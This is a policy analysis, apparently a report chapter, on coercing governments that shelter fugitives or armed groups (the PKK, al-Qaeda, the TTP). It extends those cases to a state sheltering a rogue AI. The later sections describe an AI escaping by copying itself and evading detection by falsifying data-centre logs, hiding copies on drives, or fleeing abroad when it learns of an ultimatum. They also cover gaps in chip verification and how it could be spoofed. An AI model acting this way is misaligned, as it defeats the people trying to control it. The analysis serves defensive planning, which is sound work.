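The operations against Eichmann and Kasi fully achieved their purpose because each man was wanted for past crimes and no group depended on him. Removing the leader of an active organisation has achieved less. Al-Qaeda survived bin Laden's death by appointing Zawahiri, who led it for 11 years and, according to the White House, built a structure he could direct from relative isolation. Zawahiri's death weakened al-Qaeda but did not end it.

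Capturing a leader may be more useful than killing him, because a prisoner can still call on his group to disband. After Syria expelled the leader of the PKK, Abdullah Öcalan, Turkish agents captured him in Kenya in 1999. The PKK suspended its insurgency, then resumed it in 2004. In 2025 Öcalan called on the group from prison to disband, and it announced that it would, though much else had changed by then.

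These operations did far less direct harm than a war. The Abbottabad raid killed five people, whereas the invasion of Afghanistan led to twenty years of fighting and did not catch bin Laden. But looking only at successful raids makes them seem more reliable than they are. On the day American soldiers seized al-Libi, a second team attacked the villa of an al-Shabaab leader in Somalia and failed to capture him, according to Israel National News. Governments also choose places where they expect the host to protest and then move on, so Argentina's quick reconciliation with Israel is weak evidence of how a stronger or more hostile host would react.

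Acting alone suits a case with one important target, a confirmed location and a host that might leak the plan. Pressing the host is better against a large group, because its police can arrest hundreds of people over several years, which foreign commandos cannot do. If the coercing state wants to keep the option of a raid, it should make a general public demand early. This creates a record of having made a demand, which Israel lacked after the Doha strike, without revealing when or where a raid might come. The United States could strike Zawahiri without a new warning partly because the Taliban had already pledged to keep al-Qaeda from threatening it.

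### The limit for an AI

Because an AI can copy itself, seizing or destroying one copy does not remove the others. After the Kabul strike, a separate team of analysts checked who had died, but analysts could not confirm the end of an AI that way unless they knew how many copies existed.

A raid could still make sense soon after an escape, if there were strong evidence that the system had not yet copied itself, or if investigators needed a copy to study. Sabotaging the data centres it runs on would instead target its compute, and could slow several copies at once if they shared the same machines.

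## Verifying a host's promise to restrain a sheltered actor

A raid can remove one person. A coercing state that wants a whole group kept quiet, or an AI kept switched off, usually has to accept the host's promise and then find out whether the host is keeping it. Five features make a promise easier to check and enforce:

1. It names the actor, so the host cannot claim later that it meant somebody else.
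2. It requires an act that outsiders can observe, such as closing a camp.
3. It gives someone other than the host the right to inspect.
4. It sets a deadline, after which delay counts as a breach.
5. It attaches a penalty to a breach.

A penalty does not help anyone detect cheating, but without one the host has little reason to fear detection.

| | Syria on the PKK, 1998 | The Taliban on al-Qaeda, 2020 | The Taliban on the TTP, 2025–2026 |
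|---|---|---|---|
| Named actor | The PKK and its leader, Öcalan | Al-Qaeda, but no individuals | The TTP in private; in public the Taliban deny sheltering it |
| Observable act | Öcalan's departure; closed camps | Hardly any | Some detentions and relocations |
| Inspector | None, but regular meetings | None | Agreed in principle, never set up |
| Deadline | Immediate | None for the Taliban | None |
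| Penalty | A Turkish attack | A halt to the American withdrawal | More Pakistani bombing |

### Syria and the PKK, 1998

For years Syria denied that it was sheltering Abdullah Öcalan, although he received visitors in Damascus. During the crisis of October 1998, Turkey's ambassador listed British and Italian politicians who had met him there that summer, according to Syrian records in Al Majalla's *The story behind Abdullah Öcalan’s high-profile exit from Syria*. On 6 October Syria's vice-president, Abdulhalim Khaddam, told Öcalan to go. Öcalan had agreed to leave in 1996, after Khaddam persuaded him, but had stayed. This time he flew out within two days. Khaddam wanted him to hold a press conference abroad so that everyone would know he had left Syria. Turkey could confirm his departure without an inspector because Öcalan soon turned up in Moscow and then in Rome, where he asked for asylum.

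The rest of Syria's promise was harder to check. Turkish and Syrian officials met in Adana, Turkey, on 19 and 20 October. According to the text in the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *We will carefully monitor the implementation by Syria of their commitments* (1998), Syria agreed to keep Öcalan out, ban the PKK, and stop it from running camps, raising money or crossing Syrian territory. It also gave Turkey lists of PKK members it had arrested. The two governments set up a direct telephone line between senior security officials, and each appointed two special representatives to its embassy in the other's capital. Turkey also proposed a system for monitoring the results, but the Syrian delegates promised only to pass the proposal on to their superiors. Turkey had also demanded Öcalan's extradition but did not get it.

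It is unclear whether Syria ever agreed to a penalty for failing to do its part, though in 1998 the Turkish army on the border mattered more than any written penalty. Syria Truth's *The Adana Security Agreement signed by Syria and Turkey on 20/10/1998*, an unofficial copy, includes an annex that lets Turkey take security measures up to five kilometres inside Syria if Syria fails to do its part. The Turkish ministry's version has no such annex. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan nevertheless claimed in 2019 that the agreement gave Turkey a right to enter Syria when Turkey faced threats, according to Qantara's *Syria says Turkey must pull troops to revive security pact*.

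Syria's record gave good reason to expect it to cheat. Alan Makovsky pointed out in an early analysis for the Washington Institute, an American think tank, that Syria had made most of the Adana promises before, in 1987, 1992 and 1993. The Syrian official who signed at Adana had also signed the 1993 version. Each time, Syrian support for the PKK seemed to ebb and then came back. A month after Adana, Turkish officials were reportedly unhappy with Syria's slow progress, especially on monitoring.

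Yet this time Syria largely kept its word for more than a decade. *Turkish-Syrian Relations* (Tür 2010) reports that it closed the training camps and ended its logistical support, and that a joint security committee met regularly. The Syrian minutes of a February 1999 meeting show how Turkey checked Syria's compliance. Turkey said it was satisfied overall, then asked whether the PKK had hidden American Stinger missiles in the town of Qamishli, whether a Kurdish group had a camp near Latakia, and what certain PKK members were doing. The Syrian general denied there were any missiles and said his men were hunting the Latakia group. Turkey could not go and look for itself, but it had its own intelligence, and Syria had to answer specific questions from people who might already know the truth.

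The wording had changed too little since 1993 to explain why this promise lasted. The threat of war was new, and it probably explains why Syria complied at first. Later the two governments found other reasons to cooperate. Tür describes growing trade and, after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, a shared fear of an independent Kurdish state there. The cooperation ended in 2011, when Syria's uprising made them enemies. According to a later Washington Institute analysis, Damascus let the PKK and its Syrian affiliate become active again, partly to use them against Kurdish demonstrators. Dünya's *Ankara, Damascus approve anti-terrorist pact* describes a new agreement that finally provided for extradition and joint monitoring, but the agreement could not make up for the loss of a common interest.

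### The Taliban's pledge on al-Qaeda, 2020

On 29 February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha on the withdrawal of foreign troops from Afghanistan. The United States sent the text to the Security Council in *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (Craft, 2020). The Taliban promised to stop al-Qaeda, or anyone else, from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. They would prevent such people from recruiting, training and raising money, and would not host them or issue them documents for entering the country.

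HSToday reports that a few days before the Taliban signed the agreement, the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, spoke of their promises of "severing ties with terrorists". The commitments they signed were weaker. These applied only to people who threatened the United States or its allies, so the Taliban could keep an old friend in Kabul and say that he was no threat to anyone. The Taliban also promised to send "a clear message" to dangerous people that they had no place in Afghanistan, but outsiders can hardly tell whether such a message was clear or whether the Taliban meant it.

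The American promises were much easier to check than the Taliban's. The United States would cut its force to 8,600 and leave five bases within 135 days, and the last foreign troops would go within 14 months. It also set target dates for lifting sanctions on the Taliban. The Taliban could count the soldiers and bases, but the United States got no right to visit a camp, interview a prisoner or see a list of names. The second stage of the withdrawal depended on the Taliban's "commitment and action", so the United States could halt it if the Taliban broke their promises. It gave up that leverage when its last troops left in August 2021.

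American intelligence found Ayman al-Zawahiri in Kabul less than a year after the Taliban took the city. The 2020 Doha agreement had not helped to find him, and it gave the two sides no way to settle whether his presence violated it. The United States said the Taliban had broken the agreement by sheltering him, while the Taliban said the United States had broken it with the drone strike that killed him. The Taliban's claim had some basis, because the United States had promised to refrain from using force against Afghanistan.

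The UN's Monitoring Team, a group of experts who advise the Security Council's sanctions committees on the Taliban and al-Qaeda, is the nearest thing to an inspector. Its mandate to cover al-Qaeda and Islamic State runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Doha agreement gave the team no role, and it relies heavily on information from governments, some of which, including Pakistan and India, have an interest in its findings.

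Their recent findings are bad for the Taliban all the same:

- The report on developments up to November 2025 rejected as "not credible" the Taliban's claim that no terrorist groups were using Afghan territory for attacks across its borders, according to Dawn's *Kabul’s claim of denying militants safe haven called into question*.
- A second report, covering the second half of 2025, described al-Qaeda as a "service provider" for other groups, according to Dawn's *TTP may morph into ‘extra-regional threat’*. More than 20 such organisations remained active in the country, and the Taliban had taken former fighters from several into their local security forces, as Amu TV, an Afghan broadcaster, reported.
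- The leaders of al-Qaeda's branch for the Indian subcontinent live in Kabul, according to Amu TV's *UNSC says al Qaeda’s Indian Subcontinent leaders based in Kabul*.
- In the six months to June 2026 al-Qaeda's strength in Afghanistan did not change, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, a summary from Hong Kong. The summary also mentions a new al-Qaeda camp in the province of Nuristan, and Afghan identity cards for leaders of the subcontinent branch.

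Issuing the identity cards was an observable act, but whether it broke the Taliban's promise depends on the wording. The Taliban promised not to give dangerous people legal documents "to enter Afghanistan", and these men were already there. The Taliban could also argue that the branch threatens India, which is not a treaty ally of the United States. The training camp would be a clearer breach if the report of it is right and the people training there threaten the United States or an ally.

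### The Taliban's assurances to Pakistan

After the ceasefire of October 2025, Pakistan sought a stronger commitment from the Taliban at talks in Istanbul that Turkey and Qatar mediated. At the end of the month the two sides agreed in principle to monitor the ceasefire and penalise whoever broke it. They were to settle the details on 6 November, but the talks collapsed within two days. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said the Afghans would give only verbal assurances. The Taliban said Pakistan wanted to make them responsible for its internal security.

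The Taliban's complaint reflects a real difficulty. Monitors on the border could count shells and perhaps groups of men crossing at night, but they could not easily tell whether the men who attacked a police station in Karachi had come from Afghanistan or had lived in Pakistan all along. A promise that there will be no TTP attacks is therefore a poor test of the Taliban's conduct, and a promise to close particular camps or imprison particular commanders would be a better one.

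The Taliban moved about 2,000 TTP fighters and relatives away from the border and privately warned the group to limit its attacks, according to Chu Hai College's summary, but continued to support it. Relocation makes raids less convenient, but relocated fighters still have a safe haven and can travel back to the border.

In November 2026 Pakistani sources confirmed that the Taliban had detained some TTP members. Yousaf (2026), in *Taliban feel weight of Pakistan's pressure*, reports that the sources called the move potentially cosmetic and that one did not know whether the detentions were "permanent or just an eyewash". The Taliban's supreme leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada, had also reportedly complained that fighters were leaving their areas to wage jihad without his permission, and told officials to bring them back. Pakistan said it would keep up the pressure until it saw "clear and verifiable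 action".

Pakistan could make that demand more precise. Syria gave Turkey lists of the PKK members it had arrested, and Pakistan could also ask for prisoners' names, and for Turkish or Qatari officials to visit the prisoners immediately and again six months later. One of Yousaf's sources suggested another standard, that the Taliban should treat the TTP as they treat their opponents. The Taliban have fought the local branch of Islamic State hard, so outsiders could compare how they treat the two groups. The comparison is imperfect because Islamic State is trying to overthrow the Taliban, while the TTP is their ally.

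### Checking that an AI is switched off

A coercing state might ask a host to switch a rogue AI off, to confine it to machines where it can do little harm, or to delete it. Inspectors verifying that the AI is off have to tell whether particular machines are running. Verifying confinement requires knowing what the machines are doing, and verifying deletion requires knowing that no copy survives anywhere.

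Researchers have worked out many of the verification tools for a different purpose, treaties in which governments agree to limit how they develop AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that building superintelligence with present methods could lead to human extinction. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take no position on a halt and describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use whistleblowers, staff interviews, and spying.

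Verification starts with finding the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking them from the factory, because only a few companies make advanced chips and secret data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors would compare sales records with a physical count, then install cameras to check that nobody moves the chips. Newer chips could also report their own location. A server in a known place would send the chip a signal and time the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Someone could defeat this check by extracting the secret key that the chip uses to sign its reply, then using the key to make another device pose as the chip.

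Power use then shows whether the chips are working. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws up to 700 watts under load and roughly a tenth of that when idle. If the host has promised a complete shutdown, the check is simple, because the meter should read close to zero and inspectors can seal the switch. Confinement is much harder to verify, because power readings alone probably can't distinguish permitted from forbidden work, according to Scher and Thiergart. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the more precise tools don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. A capable AI might also falsify the data centre's own logs, so inspectors should bring their own meters and keep them off its network.

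A large hidden data centre needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might reveal what the instruments miss. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues note that their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A host that terrifies its civil servants will produce few whistleblowers, although a coercing state could offer potential whistleblowers asylum and money.

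Every such scheme has to exempt small amounts of computing power, or it would cover many ordinary offices. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping chips with more than the combined power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. That limit makes sense for preventing large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier when it came out in January 2025, takes up about 700 gigabytes, so a host could run a copy without crossing the threshold. The two servers would draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars and too little for a power company to notice. The scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues would also miss them, because it covers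 only thousands of chips running for several months.

### The copy nobody can rule out

A copy that isn't running is harder still to find, because it can be stored on a drive that fits in a pocket. Inspectors can confirm that a file is a genuine copy by comparing its digital fingerprint with one supplied by the developer, then watch an official delete it. But this doesn't show whether the host has other copies.

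Nuclear inspectors can check for missing uranium by comparing how much went into a plant with how much came out. Copying an AI's files leaves the originals in place, so inspectors cannot detect it this way. Network records may show a large transfer, if the host kept them and the AI did not alter them, but they will not show somebody carrying a drive out of the building.

An inspection that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there are no hidden copies, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the coercing state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the host is cheating.

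| What the host may be hiding | Chance that inspectors would find it | Chance that the host is cheating, after they find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A large running data centre | 90 per cent | 9 per cent |
| A copy on a drive | 5 per cent | 49 per cent |

The numbers are invented, but any reasonable numbers would give a similar contrast. Adding inspectors would hardly help in the second case because there are too many places to look.

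The host itself may not know whether it has kept its promise. Syria's government knew where Öcalan was, but even a government that wants to be rid of an AI may not know whether the system copied itself to a university's servers, or to another country, before it was shut down. The government could certify in good faith that no copies remain and still be wrong.

A coercing state should press the host to isolate the machines holding the AI from every network, cut the power, seal the room, let investigators copy the logs, and only then destroy the weights. The machines hold the best evidence of where else the AI went, and wiping them in a hurry would destroy that evidence.

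### What partial verification would still buy

A stored copy does no harm until somebody runs it. If inspectors can account for the host's large data centres, an AI that restarts there will show up on the meters, and one that restarts on a few hidden servers will have much less computing power. It might still be dangerous, since even a few copies could steal money or break into other data centres. But it would act more slowly and on a smaller scale, giving other governments more time to respond.

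Confinement offers a further benefit, but only if no copy of the AI has left the building. Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to monitor every running copy of a model, and suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then watching that data centre closely. They also propose limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, mainly to prevent secret training, but the same limit would slow down theft. A connection of one megabit per second can carry a great deal of text, but a one-terabyte model would take about three months to leave through it.

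Partial verification also lets the coercing state reward the host. If it lifts sanctions only when the host proves that no copy exists, it will never lift them, and the host has no more reason to cooperate than Iraq had in the 1990s. The coercing state can instead tie relief to conditions it can observe, such as 90 days with the listed machines off and inspectors in the building. It can also grant relief in stages, as Libya did with its payments to the Lockerbie families.

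A host could then promise things that it controls: to shut down the listed sites by a stated hour, admit inspectors, hand over the logs, search any other locations the logs identify, and report any copy that reappears. It should also declare in writing that it has kept no copy. Nobody could verify the declaration, but if a copy later turned up in a ministry's safe, the host could not call it a misunderstanding. If a copy turned up on a server the host had not known about, and the host reported it at once, punishing the host would only discourage other governments from reporting.

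## Choosing measures against a government that shelters a rogue AI

No government is known to have sheltered a rogue AI, so the case for each measure has to rest on past cases involving fugitives and armed groups, and on a few published proposals. A coercing state can try to change the host's decision through demands and penalties, or attack the machines that run the AI through sabotage and force. Cutting off chips and cloud services partly serves both purposes, because it penalizes the host and limits the computing power available to the AI.

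### Demanding a shutdown

A demand for a shutdown works only if the host government agrees. The coercing state needs to know where the AI is running, have evidence it can show, and demand steps the host controls, such as cutting power at listed sites. The host can deny that the AI is there, stall, or switch off the listed machines and keep a copy.

The AI can also interfere with the ultimatum. If the host has connected it to government networks, it may learn of the demand as soon as an official mentions it in an email, and then copy itself abroad or try to persuade ministers to refuse. The coercing state should therefore deliver the demand on paper, in person, to someone who can order the AI's power cut off. The state can preserve the legal record without warning the AI by leaving a dated copy with a third government and publishing it if the host refuses.

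### Listing and sanctions

A terrorist listing would have little effect on an AI, which does not travel and probably holds money only through other people's accounts or front companies. It would affect the firms that keep the AI running, such as the data centre's operator, more. The Security Council would have to create a new list, as it would for any group with no link to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. The list would also have to cover modified copies, because changing a single number in a file of weights changes its digital fingerprint.

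Sanctions work by damaging the host's economy, so they need the cooperation of its main trading partners. The UN never banned purchases of Libyan oil, which several European countries relied on. Governments might be just as reluctant to give up medicines or software that a sheltered AI had helped produce. The AI could also weaken the sanctions by earning or stealing money for the host, or helping it find smuggling routes.

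### Cutting off chips and cloud services

A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them. A handful of governments could therefore stop most legal sales, although China is building its own supply chain.

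An embargo on AI chips would reduce the host's computing power slowly, because the host could keep using the chips it already has, typically for a few years. Smuggling would slow the decline further. A cloud provider can cut off access faster, by closing an account the same day, but it has to know which account to close, and both the host and the AI could rent computing power under false names.

This measure would be much stronger if the host's chips needed regular permission to keep working. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks of this kind, which would need approval from several governments, as a way to hold countries to a treaty. The coercing states could then stop the machines by withholding approval. However, manufacturers would have to build in the locks years before the crisis, and many governments would not want to buy chips that foreigners can disable. Scher and colleagues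 also warn that current technology for monitoring chips remotely probably has security flaws that would let owners get around it.

### Sabotaging the machines

Cyber sabotage could corrupt the AI's files, damage the cooling system or cut the data centre off from its network. The coercing state can do this without the host's agreement and may be able to deny responsibility. But it must first find a way into the systems, which can take a long time, and that way in may work only once. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds other methods short of bombing, including interfering with supply chains and spreading propaganda that inflames local anger over a data centre's use of water and electricity.

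Cyber sabotage has had modest results. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but the nuclear programme survived, and both countries bombed it in June 2025. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, though he thinks AI may change that. AI could help the attacker, but a sheltered AI that is good at finding security flaws could also fix those in its own data centre.

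### Striking data centres

Iran's strikes on commercial data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that a state can hit them. Large data centres are hard to hide or protect, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the biggest ones are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. An attacker could also target the power supply, which might kill fewer people in the building but could black out a city.

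The Iranian strikes damaged ordinary commercial sites during a war and were not aimed at destroying every copy of a particular system, so they do not show that bombing stops an AI. A host expecting an attack could spread the AI over many smaller sites or put it next to a hospital, and the AI could move its own copies. The strikes also provide little evidence of how a government would respond to an attack on a system it considered vital to its defence. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that nobody knows where states' red lines are on attacks of this kind.

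A strike may also destroy the logs that investigators need to trace other copies.

### Why global remedies are a poor substitute

If the AI has already spread widely, a government might look for a measure that works everywhere at once. Vermeer examined three such measures for RAND and found severe limits in each.

The first was to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. By his rough estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. Data centre buildings might shield the machines inside, and the damage to power grids would hurt the people trying to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

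Another option was to shut down the internet. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are on American territory. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, some 600 undersea cables, satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and governments would then have to hunt for its copies without using the internet themselves.

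Finally, governments could release simpler AI programs that compete with the rogue system for computing power or find and delete its copies. These programs are still speculative and might also escape control.

Vermeer concludes that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis. His findings also strengthen the case for acting early on a single host, because cutting the power to one data centre is far easier than any of these options.

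### The draft agreement's protective actions

Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed published rules for using force against AI facilities. It would let a member state take "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that anyone, including a country outside the treaty, was developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules, or was about to. These actions range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military attacks on AI hardware.

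They are a last resort. Except in an emergency, members must first try other measures, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The state that acts must publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, that:

1. explains the protective purpose of the action;
2. identifies the activities and assets it is targeting;
3. sets out the conditions for stopping;
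4. commits the state to stop once those conditions are met.

The action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, inspectors verify that the host has surrendered or destroyed the relevant hardware, or the acting state decides that the threat is over. Members may not use the action to seize territory or change a government, and they agree not to retaliate against an action that follows the rules. The treaty's Executive Council, which would begin with the United States and China as its only members, reviews each action and can recommend penalties for abuse.

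The stated end conditions are the best part of the design because they serve as a public assurance. The United States never gave the Taliban such an assurance in 2001, and Pakistan's open-ended bombing of Afghanistan also lacked one. The ban on regime change is also a form of assurance.

But the article was written to stop countries from building superintelligence, so it only partly fits a sheltered AI. It would cover a host whose AI was training a more powerful successor, but might not cover one that kept an escaped model running to steal data, unless that model counted as superintelligent. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, so a host outside the treaty could still treat the action as an act of war. Members also cannot settle by treaty whether self-defence allows such early attacks on a country that never joined.

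The draft would also let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory, because the Executive Council can call for one only by consensus. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host must open the suspected site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes a less formal arrangement. They argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because the winner could dominate everyone else. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

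Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. The state starts with mild interference and escalates if the rival carries on. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that fear of sabotage would lead states to accept inspections and agreed limits.

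Hendrycks and Khoja summarise the main criticisms and answer them:

- **The threat may not deter.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that giving up a project costs a state about as much as having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can still be useful, because the rival has to spend heavily on protection and may choose less dangerous methods.
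- **There may be too little time.** David Abecassis, one of the authors of the draft treaty, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks. They answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could also set earlier triggers.
- **States may attack by mistake.** Rehman's group and Jason Ross Arnold worry about poor intelligence and sudden advances. Hendrycks and Khoja say those dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM.
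- **The triggers are vague.** They reply that deterrence often works without precise limits, and give the example of American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

The answer about mistakes is only half convincing. States might well consider sabotage anyway, but a declared policy of sabotage gives them a reason to prepare for it and to suspect that everyone else is preparing too. The answer about vague triggers is reasonable for deterrence but does not apply to a sheltered AI, because the host has to do something specific. The Taliban, for example, could hardly have met a demand whose terms kept changing.

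Rehman's objection is the most serious one for a coercing state. A host has no reason to hand over its AI if the worst it faces is losing it.

### How an AI changes the host's choice

In the earlier model, a host complies if B + K is less than (p − q) × H. B is the actor's value to the host's rulers, and K is what they would lose at home by acting against it. H is the threatened harm, p is the chance of suffering it after refusing, and q is the chance of suffering it after complying.

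An AI that supplies money, research or cyber power raises B. It can also lower H by helping the host withstand sanctions or repel sabotage. If it gives the host a way to hit back, the coercing state may hesitate to carry out its threat, which lowers p. It is also hard to prove that no copies remain, which raises q. All four changes make the host more likely to refuse.

Tests in Britain show how much cyber power is at stake. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a security-reviewed design and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can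 GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The model had three advantages: nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave it a head start, and the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. The first two make the result a poor guide to attacks on a well-guarded ministry. The third is realistic here, because a host that held the weights could probably remove the safeguards itself. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Its preliminary tests of an Astra model could not rule out that level. A small country with such a system could threaten the banks and power companies of a much larger one.

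The model needs one more quantity to include sabotage. Let s be the chance that the host will lose the AI even if it refuses, because someone else destroys it. By refusing, the host then keeps only part of the AI's expected value, and it complies if:

**(1 − s) × B + K < (p − q) × H**

The table below keeps p at 0.6, q at 0.1 and K at 10. The numbers are again invented.

| Situation | B | s | H | (1 − s) × B + K | (p − q) × H | Host's choice |
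|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An armed group of modest value | 20 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 50 | Complies |
| A useful AI | 50 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 50 | Refuses |
| A useful AI that also softens the penalty | 50 | 0 | 70 | 60 | 35 | Refuses |
| The same AI, with sabotage likely to succeed | 50 | 0.6 | 70 | 30 | 35 | Complies |
| The same AI, with sabotage as the only threat | 50 | 0.6 | 0 | 30 | 0 | Refuses |
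| The same AI, with a replacement worth 30 on offer | 20 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 35 | Complies |

Rehman's objection corresponds to the fifth row. Sabotage alone cannot persuade the host, however likely it is to succeed, because the host does at least as well by waiting to see whether the sabotage works. But sabotage combined with another penalty can change the host's decision by making the AI less worth protecting.

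The last row shows a gentler way to get the same result. The coercing state could offer the host supervised access to a safer model, along with chips or cloud services, to replace what the AI was providing. The draft treaty uses a similar incentive by letting only member countries buy AI chips. However, other governments might shelter an AI in the hope of a similar offer. The coercing state could limit that risk by offering only what the host could have had by cooperating from the start.

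### Threatening the host does not threaten the AI

The model describes the host's rulers, and the AI may not care about any of the factors in it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that deterrence needs an opponent that perceives threats, weighs costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. An uncontrolled AI may not do these things. Once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power, sanctions, lawsuits and even force may have little effect on it.

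Armed groups pose a milder version of the same problem. Sanctions on Afghanistan had little effect on al-Qaeda, but the Taliban's police could at least have tried to arrest bin Laden. By the time a host decides to comply, a rogue AI may control the systems the host would use to do so. The AI might also threaten to shut down the host's hospitals or publish its secrets, which would raise K. The coercing state can reduce this danger by helping the host prepare manual controls and backup systems before anyone cuts the power.

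Governments might also try to bargain with the AI or threaten it directly. Vermeer excluded deterring, coercing and persuading a rogue AI from his study but thought such methods were probably critical to an overall strategy. They are untested, so depending on them would be unwise. A threat to destroy the AI's machines could make it copy itself sooner.

### A weak state, a middle power and a nuclear power

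The same measure can suit one host and be useless or disastrous against another.

| | Weak state | Middle power | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it might not comply | It cannot find or remove the AI | It values the AI and can absorb some punishment | It values the AI and can retaliate |
| Best first step | Send engineers and equipment | Make a private demand and offer a replacement | Hold private talks and share evidence of the danger |
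| Most useful pressure | On the foreign firms that supply the data centre | Sanctions, with a cut-off of chips and cloud services | Limits on trade and chips, if allies agree |
| Role of force | Seldom needed, and preferably with consent | Sabotage or strikes on known sites, as a last resort | Almost none |

**A weak state** probably has few large data centres, and foreign companies may own or supply them. Those companies can often cut off the AI faster than the government can. Punishing the government would make it less able to help. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that war may also make it harder to notice that an AI is out of control, to work out who is responsible for its actions, and to intervene. This is speculative, but it is another reason to send experts before making threats. If the government relies on the AI to run its army or ministries, the experts will also have to replace the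 services it provides.

Coercion has the best chance of making a difference against a middle power. Its government can shut the AI down, it needs foreign trade and chips, and it cannot easily retaliate against a great power unless the AI gives it the means. Iran's nuclear programme is the closest precedent. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, whereas sabotage in 2010 had not ended the programme. This precedent favours easing sanctions in stages over using force, although an AI, unlike a centrifuge, could become more dangerous during years of negotiation. A middle power may also have a protector on the Security Council, as Pakistan does, so the coercing state should approach the protector early and stress that the AI could threaten it too.

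**A nuclear power** can deter a strike by threatening severe retaliation. Nuclear weapons do not rule out every use of force. The United States raided Abbottabad, Pakistan, in 2011 and India bombed sites in Pakistan in 2025, but those attacks were aimed at a fugitive and at militant groups. A government might see an attack on an AI that supported its armed forces as an attempt to disarm the country. Sanctions are unlikely to be enough either. Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

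When the host is a nuclear power, the coercing state's best argument is that the AI endangers the host too. It can share technical evidence that the system deceives its operators or has hidden copies of itself, and offer inspections of its own data centres in return. The host may suspect a trick to take away its advantage, especially if the evidence comes from a rival's intelligence service. Scher and colleagues recommend that the United States and China set up AI hotlines now, which would at least let their experts compare evidence before either government had to decide whether to believe it.

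## Comparing the speed of coercion with the speed of an AI

A measure against a host state also has to work before the AI spreads beyond the host's control. The older cases show how long each stage of coercion can take. Each interval below starts at the triggering event.

| Case | Trigger | First demand | First new penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Taliban, 1998 | Embassy bombings, 7 August 1998 | Already made that April | 13 days (missile strikes) | The Taliban refused |
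| The Taliban, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 6 days in private, 9 in public | 26 days (bombing) | 63 days: the Taliban lost Kabul, but bin Laden escaped |
| Libya | Lockerbie bombing, 21 December 1988 | 35 months | Nearly 40 months (flight ban and arms embargo) | 10 years and 3 months: Libya handed over the suspects |
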